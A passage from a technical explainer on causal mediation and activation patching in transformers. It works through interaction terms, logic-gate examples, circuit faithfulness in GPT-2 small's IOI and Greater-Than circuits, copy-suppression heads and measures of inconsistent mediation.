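*Attributing Effects to Interactions* (VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) describes the expression in the two middle rows as the usual measure of interaction on an additive scale. Mediated interaction is this quantity multiplied by the treatment's effect on the mediator. The curvature formula has the same structure, with H̄ in place of the interaction contrast and the vectors δ_M and δ_B in place of changes from 0 to 1.

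The four-way version can also incorporate mean ablation. Let m* be a head's mean activation. The controlled direct effect is then Y(a, m*) − Y(a', m*), which takes two extra runs. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the reference interaction as the PDE minus the controlled direct effect. With m* = 0.5 in the toy model, the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction are both 1, which sum to the PDE of 2. The choice of m* affects only how the PDE is divided, because the formulas for the PIE and INT don't contain m*, so they stay at 1 and −2.

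### Patching several components together

INT treats everything outside one component as a single block. Most circuit studies also remove or keep whole sets of components, and the effect of a set can differ from the sum of its members' effects.

Let N(∅) be the output of the clean run, N(A) the output after noising component A, and N(A,B) the output after noising both A and B. The cross-component interaction of the pair is the joint effect minus the two separate ones:

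xINT(A,B) = [N(∅) − N(A,B)] − [N(∅) − N(A)] − [N(∅) − N(B)]

= N(A) + N(B) − N(A,B) − N(∅)

It is also equal to the change in A's effect once B is already noised, and to the change in B's effect once A is. With three components there are three such pairs, and a further term for the triple covers whatever the single effects and the pairs leave unexplained. In general, for a set T,

xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) N(R), summed over all subsets R of T, including the empty set

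and the joint effect of noising a set is exactly the sum of its members' TIEs plus the xINT of every group of two or more members. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove this, and then replace each TIE with PIE + INT, which separates each component's interaction with its bypass from the interactions among the patched components.

The expansion holds for any function of any set of components, so it can't be used to predict anything until someone shows that the higher-order terms are small. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, it also has about 67 million terms for groups of two or more heads, 325 of which are for pairs.

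The early MLPs in the Greater-Than circuit are a small worked case. Vaidvanathan and colleagues took the mean logit of the year endings above the starting year, minus the mean logit of the others, and replaced each MLP's output with its average over prompts whose year ended in 01. Replacing the MLP in layer 1 lowered the measure by 0.374, and replacing the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. These effects sum to 0.891, but replacing both lowered it by 1.107. The difference, +0.216, is their xINT. The other pairs are:

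| Pair of MLPs | xINT, mean ablation | xINT, values from the matched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 0 and 1 | −0.286 | −0.282 |
| Layers 0 and 2 | −0.391 | −0.429 |
| Layers 0 and 3 | −0.361 | −0.394 |
| Layers 1 and 2 | +0.216 | +0.194 |
| Layers 1 and 3 | −0.039 | −0.057 |
| Layers 2 and 3 | +0.134 | +0.087 |

Michael Hanna and colleagues, who first described this circuit in 2023, portrayed the early MLPs as a chain in which each one relies on those before it, except that layer 2 doesn't rely on layer 1. In a chain, removing an early link spoils the input to later ones, so also removing a later link does less additional damage, and xINT should be negative. The positive values for layer 2 with layers 1 and 3 suggest that their functions overlap and each can partly compensate for the loss of the other. Hanna and colleagues did not remove combinations of MLPs, so there is no earlier result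 to check this against. The signs are the same under both kinds of replacement, so they are unlikely to be an artifact of mean ablation.

To get contributions that sum exactly, a researcher can remove components one at a time and credit each with the additional loss. Removing layer 1 first credits it with 0.374 and layer 2 with the remaining 0.733. In the reverse order, layer 2 gets 0.517 and layer 1 gets 0.590. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* obtains an exact decomposition similarly, by measuring each successive path's effect with the earlier paths already set to their treated values. The paper also notes that another common set of path effects does not generally sum to the total effect, so dividing each one by their sum doesn't give a proportion of the total. The same is true of patching scores. Any rule that forces them to sum to the total has to assign the interaction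 to one or more components, and nothing in the four measurements favors one order over the other.

### Removing the circuit does more damage than removing every head

Interaction among large groups can produce stranger results. Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised three sets of heads in GPT-2 small on 1000 pairs of IOI sentences, using the three-name sentences as the source of corrupted values:

| Heads noised | Fall in logit difference |
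|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 ± 0.08 |
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 ± 0.14 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 ± 0.15 |

Noising every head does less damage than noising only the circuit. This was true for 860 of the 1000 individual pairs, so the effect was not caused by a few odd sentences.

The logit difference normally averages about 3.6. Noising the circuit lowers it to roughly −1.1, so the model now prefers the wrong name. Noising the other 118 heads as well raises it by 1.08, to around zero, but noising those same heads with the circuit intact lowers it by 1.44. As a group, then, the 118 heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact and lower it when the circuit is noised. The xINT between the two groups is the effect of noising both minus the effects of noising each alone, 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or about −2.5. This matches the change in the 118 heads'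 effect from +1.44 to −1.08 when the circuit is noised.

The experiment treats the 118 heads as a block and therefore cannot identify which of them favor the wrong name. They still process a sentence in which "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so one possibility is that some of them respond to how often a name occurs. Whatever the cause, the drop in performance from removing a circuit isn't the percentage of the behavior that the circuit explains, because here that percentage would be about 130.

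An earlier experiment had the same result for edges, the connections between components. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six published circuits. To test whether a circuit was necessary for its task, they compared the damage from removing it with the damage from removing random circuits, assembled from random paths between the model's input and output. For all four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers, removing the proposed circuit did more damage than removing a random one of the same size from the rest of the model. Shi and colleagues then enlarged the random circuits, expecting that at some size removing them would do more damage than removing the proposed one. For IOI and Greater-Than this never happened, and even removing the complete model had less effect than removing the circuit.

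Shi and colleagues saw that result when they filled the removed connections with values from a matched prompt, but not when they filled them with zeros. With matched prompts, replacing every connection reproduces the corrupted run, so the damage equals the total effect, and removing only the circuit can push the output past that point. Filling every connection with zeros does not reproduce an ordinary run. Shi and colleagues concluded that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit, because it is sensitive to artifacts of the dataset. For IOI, interaction between the circuit and the rest of the model is a more specific explanation.

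They also removed edges from the circuits step by step, starting with the least important. The Greater-Than circuit stayed as faithful to the full model after losing about half of its edges. The IOI circuit could lose about a fifth, but its faithfulness rose and fell as edges were removed, which they attribute to features such as the negative name movers. The two circuits from compiled Tracr programs passed all of the strictest tests, while the IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all of them. This may be partly because most compiled programs have almost no interaction, although those circuits are also correct by construction.

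### AND, OR and XOR

Heimersheim and Nanda explain disagreements between noising and denoising with two logic gates. In an AND gate the output needs both inputs, and in an OR gate either one is enough. Let A and B be two components whose values are 0 on the corrupted input and 1 on the clean one, and suppose nothing else affects the output.

In the AND gate, denoising A sets it to 1 while B stays at 0, so the output stays at 0 and the PIE is 0. Noising A sets it to 0 while B stays at 1, so the output falls from 1 to 0 and the TIE is 1. The results swap for the OR gate, because denoising A is enough to turn the output on, while noising A has no effect when B is still 1. The drug that works only together with the proteins it activates is an AND gate, so its PDE and PIE are both zero.

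| How A and B combine | PIE of A | TIE of A | INT of A | Effect of noising both | xINT of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| XOR (one input but not both) | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Chain (A sets B, and B sets the output) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The gates also illustrate curvature. Suppose that A and B write in the same direction and that later layers respond only to their sum, which is 0, 1 or 2. If the response has a threshold, staying flat until the sum reaches 1 and then rising, the components form an AND gate and INT is positive. If the response saturates, rising until the sum reaches 1 and then leveling off, they form an OR gate and INT is negative. If the response rises and then falls back to 0, they form an XOR gate.

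GPT-2 small has heads that resemble AND and OR gates. The induction head 5.5 has a PIE of +0.020 and a TIE of +1.082, close to an AND. It helps to detect that a name occurs twice, and the later heads cannot use that information in a corrupted sentence with three different names. Noising ranks all nine of the circuit's duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, while denoising ranks only 5.5 that high, at 19. The backup head 10.10 looks more like part of an OR, with a PIE of +0.481 and a TIE of +0.113. However, its effect barely changes when the name movers are removed, so they are not the alternative that makes it redundant. Researchers who use only noising or only denoising will miss one of these groups.

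AND and OR gates can hide an effect but cannot reverse its sign. Turning on an input to either gate never turns the output off, whatever the other input is, so neither the PIE nor the TIE can be negative. The same is true of any network built only from AND and OR gates. If a component's value is inverted before it enters a gate, both effects are negative or zero, so their signs still don't conflict.

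The signs conflict only if the component raises the output in one context and lowers it in another. XOR does this, and so do two opposing paths, in which a component adds to the output directly but also switches off something that would have added more. These are essentially the same, because an XOR gate built from AND and OR gates has to use the same input both as it is and inverted. The toy model m + 2b − 2mb is an XOR gate with an extra b added, and the previous section first interpreted it as a pair of opposing paths.

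Head 9.6 has a positive PIE and a negative TIE, so it cannot be simply one input to an AND or an OR. Neither can the block of 118 heads outside the circuit. If another component backs up 9.6, as in an OR, the noising effect of 9.6 can fall to zero but not below it. For the effect to be negative, the replacement would have to contribute more than 9.6 did, or removing 9.6 would have to weaken something that works against the right answer.

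### The signs of INT and xINT run opposite ways

In the table of gates, an AND has an INT of +1 and an xINT of −1. In general, xINT = −INT when A and B are the only components that matter and neither feeds the other, because the two formulas then contain the same four outputs with opposite signs. INT compares effects as the context changes from corrupted to clean, and xINT compares them as it changes from clean to corrupted. A reader who sees "positive interaction" in a paper has to check which formula it comes from to tell whether the components cooperate or substitute for each other.

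This mirror relation fails for the chain, whose INT is zero and xINT is −1 even though every step is linear. Once a researcher has overwritten B, patching A no longer changes the output, so the two effects overlap completely. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute xINT to nonlinearities that the patched components share. This is right for components in the same layer, which cannot feed one another, but for components in different layers, xINT can also arise because one is upstream of the other. A negative xINT therefore doesn't distinguish an AND gate from a chain. Also measuring the PIE does, because it is zero for an input to an AND gate and equal to the TIE for a link in a chain.

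In the IOI circuit, all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have negative xINT, from −0.004 to −0.503. Part of the explanation is that these heads form a chain, in which the earlier heads supply information to the S-inhibition heads. But the earlier heads have small PIEs and mostly much larger TIEs, so they also seem to depend on something that only the clean sentence provides. The S-inhibition heads have positive xINT with the negative name movers, even though the negative name movers also have positive INT. A single head's INT therefore does not show how that head interacts with any particular other head.

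"Larger" and "smaller" are also ambiguous for negative effects. Removing the S-inhibition head 8.6 changes the TIE of the negative name mover 10.7 from −1.25 to −0.62. The xINT is positive (+0.63), but 10.7 now has about half its former influence.

Confusion about the sign can reverse a conclusion. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov switched off learned features one, two or three at a time and measured the effects on features in a later layer. Among 5,000 cases with at least one significant effect, the joint effect of removing three features was smaller than the sum of their separate effects in 94.1% and larger in 0.14%. On average, the joint effect was about 0.59 of the sum for three features, compared with 0.74 for pairs.

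Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy and concludes that the model has no gates that need several of these features at once. But in experiments that remove features, an AND gate would also make the joint effect smaller than the sum of the single effects, because removing one input already has the full effect. Redundancy of the OR kind would make the single effects small and the joint effect large, which almost never happened. Other kinds of overlap could also produce these numbers, for example if a later feature cannot fall below zero and a single removal takes it most of the way there. Still, the data do not rule out AND gates, and if anything they fit AND gates better than OR-type redundancy.

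### Whether one signed number can describe a pair

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*. They argue that any signed score for a pair of components mixes up redundancy and synergy (components achieving more together than separately). Their proof concerns the XOR of three bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

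1. Each bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a removed bit gets a random value.
2. If even one bit is random, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the other two are. The expected output is therefore ½ with no bits known, with one known and with two known.
3. Learning one bit changes nothing, and learning a second changes nothing either. Every single effect and every pairwise interaction is zero.
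4. Learning the third bit moves the expected output from ½ to the true answer, a change of +½ or −½. The whole effect belongs to the triple.

One family of pair scores, which includes the Shapley-Taylor index, therefore gives zero for every pair and misses the effect. Another family, which includes the Shapley interaction index, averages a pair's interaction over contexts. That index gives half its weight to the case where the third bit is unknown, which contributes zero, and half to the case where it is known, which contributes ±½, so each pair scores ±¼ even though no pair has an effect by itself.

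The proof is correct but narrower than the objection. A three-way XOR contains no redundancy, so it can't show that a score fails to distinguish redundancy from synergy. It shows that scores for pairs can lose or misplace an effect that requires three components, and Aghilar and colleagues say that it isn't a general impossibility result. The zeros also depend on the random replacements. If the inputs are fixed, for example with three 1s as the clean input and three 0s as the corrupted one, noising any single bit has an effect of 1, each pair has an xINT of −2, and the triple has an xINT of +4. These add up to 3 − 6 + 4 = 1, the correct joint effect. The full expansion therefore represents the three-way XOR if the researcher measures the triple and doesn't average over many replacements first.

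Their alternative gives each component three numbers, all calculated from its gain, which is how much the loss falls when the component is restored. The gain is measured in every context, meaning every possible combination of the other components. Uniqueness (U) is the smallest gain in any context. Redundancy (R) is the gain with all other components removed, minus U. Synergy (S) is the largest gain in any context, minus the gain with all other components removed. For each bit in the three-way XOR, U and R are zero and S is ½.

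They tried this on ten heads of the IOI circuit, running all 1024 combinations of kept and removed heads with mean ablation. They also scored pairs for synergy and redundancy, each time taking the strongest value in any context. The averages for several kinds of pair were:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
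| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |

The name movers are better evidence for the objection than the proof is. They have both substantial synergy and substantial redundancy, which suggests that the same two heads cooperate in some contexts and substitute for each other in others. Much of this would cancel out in a single signed average. But the averages cover only three pairs, so the synergy and the redundancy may come from different pairs. For induction heads paired with S-inhibition heads, a signed score would lose almost nothing, and the result agrees with the negative xINT that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found for those pairs. A caption in the paper describes pairs of heads with the same role as dominated by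 redundancy, but synergy is larger in both rows for such pairs.

Head 9.6 has a U of −1.214, an R of 1.368 and an S of 0.038. Restoring the head therefore lowers the logit difference by about 1.2 in its worst context and raises it by only about 0.19 in its best. This result, obtained with a different replacement method, confirms that the sign of the head's effect depends on the state of other heads.

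Aghilar and colleagues say that patching single heads nearly misses 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11, but this result depends on their baseline. They restore one head while the other nine stay ablated, and 9.9 then has an effect of −0.052. In the denoising experiment of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, the same head has an effect of +2.575, the largest in the model. The results probably differ because a head left unablated recomputes its output from its current inputs. Without the S-inhibition heads, 9.9 receives little information about which name to copy. Denoising instead inserts the output that 9.9 computed when those heads were working.

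The three numbers also don't show how many components have to act together, because each bit in a two-way XOR gets the same scores as each bit in a three-way XOR (zero, zero and ½). U is a minimum over contexts, so a single unusual combination of ablated heads can determine it, even if nothing similar occurs in normal use.

The full method also takes a lot of compute because it tests every combination of components. For ten heads, it takes 1,024 runs per prompt, compared with 56 for measuring each head alone and each pair. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, it would take about 67 million. Researchers can sample combinations instead, but a sample may miss a component's worst context, so sampling tends to overstate U.

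If the replacement values are random, each combination also needs repeated runs. Suppose the loss ranges over one unit and a researcher wants the average loss for each of the 1024 combinations to be within 0.1 of its true value, with 95% confidence that all of them are. The bound that Aghilar and colleagues prove then requires about 530 runs of each combination, or roughly 540,000 in all. The bound assumes that the loss has fixed limits, but a logit difference has none, so Aghilar and colleagues also report ordinary confidence intervals for language models.

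## Components that work against the behavior

Unlike head 9.6, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 hurt whichever sentence the rest of the model is processing. Of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, they have the two lowest scores under both denoising and noising, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured them:

| Head | PIE (denoising) | INT | TIE (noising) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | −1.614 ± 0.064 | +0.365 ± 0.027 | −1.249 ± 0.057 |
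| 11.10 | −0.849 ± 0.040 | +0.021 ± 0.006 | −0.828 ± 0.039 |

Mediation analysts call this kind of opposition to the total effect suppression, a word that researchers on language models use for something else.

### Two meanings of suppression

In mediation analysis, suppression (or inconsistent mediation) means that a cause affects an outcome through paths with opposite signs, which partly cancel. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood, 2000) compares suppression with ordinary mediation and confounding. Analysts measure all three in the same way, by adding a third variable to the analysis and seeing how the relationship between cause and outcome changes. With suppression, the relationship gets stronger, because holding the third variable constant removes a path that opposed the others.

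One example is a randomized trial of a program to discourage steroid use among high school football players. The program reduced the players' intentions to use steroids, with a total effect of −0.139. But it also increased the number of reasons for using steroids, and players with more reasons tended to have stronger intentions. This indirect path had an effect of +0.042, and the direct effect was −0.181. If the program had not changed the number of reasons, it would have reduced intentions by about 30% more than it did.

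An attention head that suppresses a token lowers that token's logit, which can help the behavior if the token is a wrong answer. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied the IOI task in Pythia models, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. In the fully trained models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, one head helps by lowering the logit of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Early in training, the models prefer the repeated name. Transplanting the head's mature parameters into those early checkpoints produced 35% to 68% of the improvement in logit difference that the rest of training brought.

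A component can also work against the behavior by raising the logit of a wrong answer. Head 11.2 in GPT-2 small attends to the first "John" and raises the logit for "John". Its PIE and TIE are both −0.36, so it is a suppressor in the mediation sense.

| | Lowers a name's logit | Raises a name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Works against the behavior | 10.7 and 11.10 (right name) | 11.2 (wrong name) |
| Supports the behavior | The mature Pythia head (wrong name) | 9.9 (right name) |

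### Why the proportion mediated breaks down

The usual summary of a mediation result is the proportion mediated, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. In the steroid trial it is 0.042 / −0.139, or about −0.30. A proportion cannot be negative, so this number is not the share of the reduction that the indirect path explains. As the two paths get closer to canceling, the total effect approaches zero and the ratio grows in magnitude without limit. If they cancel completely, the ratio is undefined, even though both paths may be strong.

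Sium, Shafee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation*, propose two measures that replace the total effect in the denominator with the combined size of the paths, L = |DE| + |IE|, where DE and IE are the direct and indirect effects:

- mediated magnitude share = |IE| / L
- degree of suppression = 1 − |TE| / L

The magnitude share and the degree of suppression both stay between 0 and 1. When the paths have the same sign, the magnitude share equals the proportion mediated and the degree of suppression is zero. In the steroid trial L is 0.223, so the indirect path has a share of 0.19 and the degree of suppression is 0.38. The degree of suppression is larger because it includes the canceled part of both paths. The indirect path of 0.042 cancels an equal amount of the direct one, and 0.084 / 0.223 = 0.38. With a single mediator and opposing paths, the degree of suppression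 is always twice the smaller share, so it adds no information beyond the shares.

It is more useful with several mediators. Sium and colleagues give an invented example in which a treatment raises a health risk through blood pressure and lowers it through inflammation:

| Path | Effect | Effect / total | Magnitude share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | +0.10 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Through blood pressure | +0.60 | 4.00 | 0.48 |
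| Through inflammation | −0.55 | −3.67 | 0.44 |
| Total | +0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ordinary proportions sum to 1, but "400% through blood pressure" is hard to interpret. The magnitude shares show two large paths of similar size. The degree of suppression is 1 − 0.15 / 1.25 = 0.88.

Sium and colleagues also simulated a case with a direct effect of 0.40 and an indirect effect of −0.38, where the true proportion mediated is −19. Over 10,000 simulated datasets of 500 observations each, estimates of the proportion ranged from about −13,800 to 24,300. Estimates of the magnitude share, whose true value is 0.49, stayed between 0.32 and 0.64.

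The new measures discard the signs of the path effects, so a reader still needs the effects themselves. The measures also depend on how the analyst divides the paths. Splitting one path into two parts with opposite signs leaves the total effect unchanged but raises the degree of suppression. Many such divisions are possible in a transformer, because a head's effect can be split into a direct route to the output and routes through each later component.

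### Normalized patching scores

A patching effect reported as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs is also a proportion mediated: PIE / TE for denoising and TIE / TE for noising. It has the same weakness. On the IOI task, the total effect should be close to the normal logit difference of 3.6, because the three-name sentence favors neither name. With that figure, the scores are roughly:

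| Head | Denoising score | Noising score |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 9.6 | 0.30 | −0.13 |
| 10.7 | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| 11.10 | −0.24 | −0.23 |

Scores can also exceed 1. Noising head 10.7 leaves the model with about 135% of its original logit difference. A plot with a color scale from 0 to 1 would hide scores below 0 and above 1.

A small total effect distorts the scores more. The total for a single sentence pair has no sampling error, but it may still be near zero. Suppose that a patch raises the logit difference by 0.5 on each of two pairs, with total effects of 4.0 and 0.1. Dividing each effect by its total gives scores of 0.125 and 5, which average 2.56. Dividing the average effect by the average total gives 0.24. If the second total were −0.1, its score would be −5 and the average −2.44, even though the patch shifted the logits toward the right answer on both pairs.

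The order of averaging and dividing therefore matters, and some papers average the ratios. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studies questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". It divides each pair's change by that pair's own total effect, then averages the results. The paper analyzes only cases in which the negation changed the model's answer to a suitable alternative. This gives some protection, because the total effect on such a pair should usually be positive, though it could still be small.

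The measures from Sium and colleagues would keep the scores within bounds, but they assume that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. In a network, the total can be split this way as either TE = PIE + TDE or TE = TIE + PDE. With a total of 3.6, the degree of suppression for head 10.7 is 0.47 under the first split and 0.41 under the second. For head 9.6, it is zero under the first and 0.21 under the second. Head 10.7 therefore shows inconsistent mediation in either context, while head 9.6 shows it only when the rest of the model runs on the clean sentence. The version for several mediators also requires that they do not affect each other, which rules out most sets of heads from different layers.

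### What the negative name movers do

It is odd that training would produce heads that lower the score of the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained it by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text instead of a single task. They concluded that its main role is copy suppression:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
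2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct "war" more likely.

On the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", while head 10.7 attends back to "Mary" and lowers its score. In this account, the negative name movers lower the correct answer's score, whereas Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe them as writing the wrong answer to the output.

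Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. One pair of weight matrices determines which tokens a head attends to, and another determines what it then writes, so a researcher can study each pair without running the model on any text. For every token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated how head 10.7 would change the logits if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most.

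Next, McDougall and colleagues tested what attracts the head's attention. For each token, they gave the head the direction in the residual stream that predicts that token, and calculated how strongly it would attend to every token in the vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, it would attend most strongly to the predicted token itself. The match was much weaker when they replaced the predicted token's direction with the model's internal representation of the token as an input. This suggests that the head wasn't simply matching similar vectors, which was possible because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them.

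The weights show what the head would do under idealized conditions. To estimate how much of its actual behavior this covers, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and from that output they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit. They replaced the rest with averages. They then compared the model's predictions with the original ones using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

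effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression left) / (divergence with the head's whole direct effect averaged out)

The result was 76.9%, which covers only the head's direct effect on the output, though most of its effect on the model's loss takes that route. The figure also depends on the metric. In the version published in 2024, McDougall and colleagues report that copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% when increases and decreases on individual tokens cannot offset each other. The restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so 76.9% is less distinctive than it sounds, although no other head they tested scored higher. McDougall and colleagues don't claim to explain when the head activates or how strongly.

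Copy suppression may also explain why 10.7 has a positive INT while 11.10's is close to zero. Both heads suppress copying, and 11.10 comes later. If 10.7 stops lowering "Mary" in the clean run, 11.10 has more to suppress, so removing 10.7 raises "Mary" less than it otherwise would. No later head seems to offset the removal of 11.10 in this way.

### Whether a head that harms the task is a defect

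Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 raises the model's average loss on ordinary text, so the head is useful overall. A researcher who had only the patching results might wrongly conclude that the model would be better without it.

One explanation for why some components work against the behavior is that they improve the model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the tokens it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 makes the model less overconfident by spreading out its predictions, while most other heads do the opposite.

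As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that copying an earlier token is right nine times in ten, but the model gives the copied token a probability of 0.99 and leaves 0.01 for the token that is correct otherwise. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, which averages 0.47. If a head lowers the copied token's probability to 0.90 and the alternative gets the rest, the average loss falls to 0.33. The average improves because the head slightly increases the loss in nine cases out of ten but reduces it by much more in the tenth.

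In every sentence of the IOI dataset, the right answer is a name that appeared earlier, so lowering the score of a correctly copied name can only hurt. The dataset therefore cannot show the benefit of copy suppression, and one would expect a head that improves calibration to have a negative effect on it. The harm is also small, since the model almost always gives the right name a higher score than the other name even with head 10.7 in place.

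Training may have produced the head for some reason other than calibration. McDougall and colleagues say that the improvement in calibration could be incidental, and that such heads might instead form to correct indiscriminate copying by earlier layers. Another theory is that they counteract a tendency to repeat the current token, which can arise when a model uses the same matrix for input and output. This wouldn't explain why similar heads appear in models with separate matrices. The argument against calling head 10.7 a defect doesn't depend on any of these theories, because it is based on the head's measured effect on the loss.

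That effect is an average over very mixed results. On web text, 10.7 harms almost as many predictions as it helps. This is normal for GPT-2 small, where most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens. Head 8.10 has a harmful direct effect on most tokens, yet it is one of the S-inhibition heads and the fourth most helpful head on the IOI task, as measured by noising. The sign of a head's effect on one task is therefore poor evidence of its value to the model. Someone who needed only IOI completions could reasonably remove 10.7, but the reason would be the task rather than a fault in the head.

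### The harm depends on other heads

If 10.7 and 11.10 suppress whatever the model is already predicting, they should do less harm when the prediction is weaker. The S-inhibition heads provide a test, because they steer the name movers toward the right name. Adding the cross-component interactions that Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured to each negative name mover's TIE gives its effect once a given S-inhibition head is gone:

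| S-inhibition head removed | TIE of 10.7 | TIE of 11.10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.25 | −0.83 |
| 7.3 | −1.08 | −0.72 |
| 7.9 | −0.88 | −0.58 |
| 8.10 | −0.80 | −0.61 |
| 8.6 | −0.62 | −0.41 |

The harm shrinks in all eight cases, and without 8.6 it roughly halves for both heads. Removing all three name movers makes the TIE of 10.7 slightly positive. This is good evidence for copy suppression over the simpler account that the heads always subtract a fixed amount from the right name.

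Interaction is symmetric, so the negative name movers also mask part of head 8.6's contribution. The TIE of 8.6 rises from +1.21 in the intact model to +1.84 when 10.7 is noised. Head 8.6 strengthens the prediction of "Mary", and 10.7 responds by partly offsetting this increase, which is inconsistent mediation inside the circuit. Ordinary noising still ranks 8.6 first, but the same masking could make a head with a smaller effect look unimportant.

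### Suppressive components in larger models

McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppressing heads in Pythia models with up to about 6 billion parameters and in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Even the strongest of these heads in the Llama models have much smaller direct effects than head 10.7, perhaps because a model with more heads spreads copy suppression across more of them. On the IOI task, the Llama heads did not divide into positive and negative ones. Copy suppression therefore seems common, but a pair of heads that clearly opposes the correct name may occur only in smaller models.

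Yoon and colleagues studied negation in newer models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. When asked what is *not* the capital of Spain, the model must avoid "Madrid". Several heads in its middle layers attend less to "Spain" than they do without the negation, so they add less to the score for "Madrid". Restoring what they normally carry from "Spain" shifts the preference back toward the original answer. Yoon and colleagues call this suppression, but these heads mostly stop adding to the answer's score, rather than subtracting from it as head 10.7 does. Their effect also has the same direction as the negation's total effect, so they are not suppressors in the mediation sense. The tested models would benefit from more of this suppression, because across eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, negation left the answer unchanged in 37% to 71% of the cases where the original answer was correct,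 and more often when the model had been confident.

Single neurons can also reduce confidence without targeting any token. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes earlier research on "entropy neurons" in the last MLP layer. These neurons write in directions that hardly affect any logit directly, but they increase the norm of the residual stream, so the normalization step before the output scales everything down, including the gaps between logits. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing the three strongest entropy neurons from GPT-2 medium changed the spread of the predictions much more than the loss. In versions of the model without the normalization step, removing them had almost no effect on the loss. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after post-training (the further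 training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), so these neurons can't explain why the two differ in confidence.

A neuron that reduces the model's confidence in general could appear to work against the right answer in a patching experiment. Suppose it is active only on the clean sentence, where it shrinks every logit by 10% and so reduces a logit difference of 4.0 to 3.6. Noising it restores the difference to 4.0, which gives a TIE of −0.4. Denoising inserts its clean activation into a run where the logit difference is zero, and a 10% reduction leaves that at zero, so the PIE is 0. The negative name movers have clearly negative scores in both experiments, which a general reduction in confidence would not produce.

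## Components that respond when another is removed

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 reduce performance less once the S-inhibition heads are removed, because they then have less to suppress. Responses like this affect every patching experiment that lets the rest of the model recompute. If later components make up for part of what a patch removes, the patched component looks less important than it is, and if they more than make up for it, the measured effect has the wrong sign.

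### A head's direct effect and its total effect

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0, and one head contributes 1.0 of it by writing straight to the output. Noising replaces the head's output with one that favors neither name, so that 1.0 is lost. Later components then recompute, and the head's total effect (here its TIE) is 1.0 minus whatever they add in response. With invented numbers:

| Response of later components | Logit difference after noising | Direct effect | Total effect |
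|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| +0.6 | 3.6 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| +1.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| +1.4 | 4.4 | +1.0 | −0.4 |

The head's output is the same in every row, but a researcher who saw only the last column would call the head helpful, weakly helpful, irrelevant or harmful, depending on the row.

A response of +0.6 could come from a backup that contributed nothing before and now adds 0.6, or from a suppressor that was subtracting 0.6 in reaction to the head and has now stopped. The logit difference ends at 3.6 in both cases, so removing the head doesn't show which one happened. Two recent papers disagree about which mechanism usually explains self-repair.

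### From backup heads to self-repair in ordinary text

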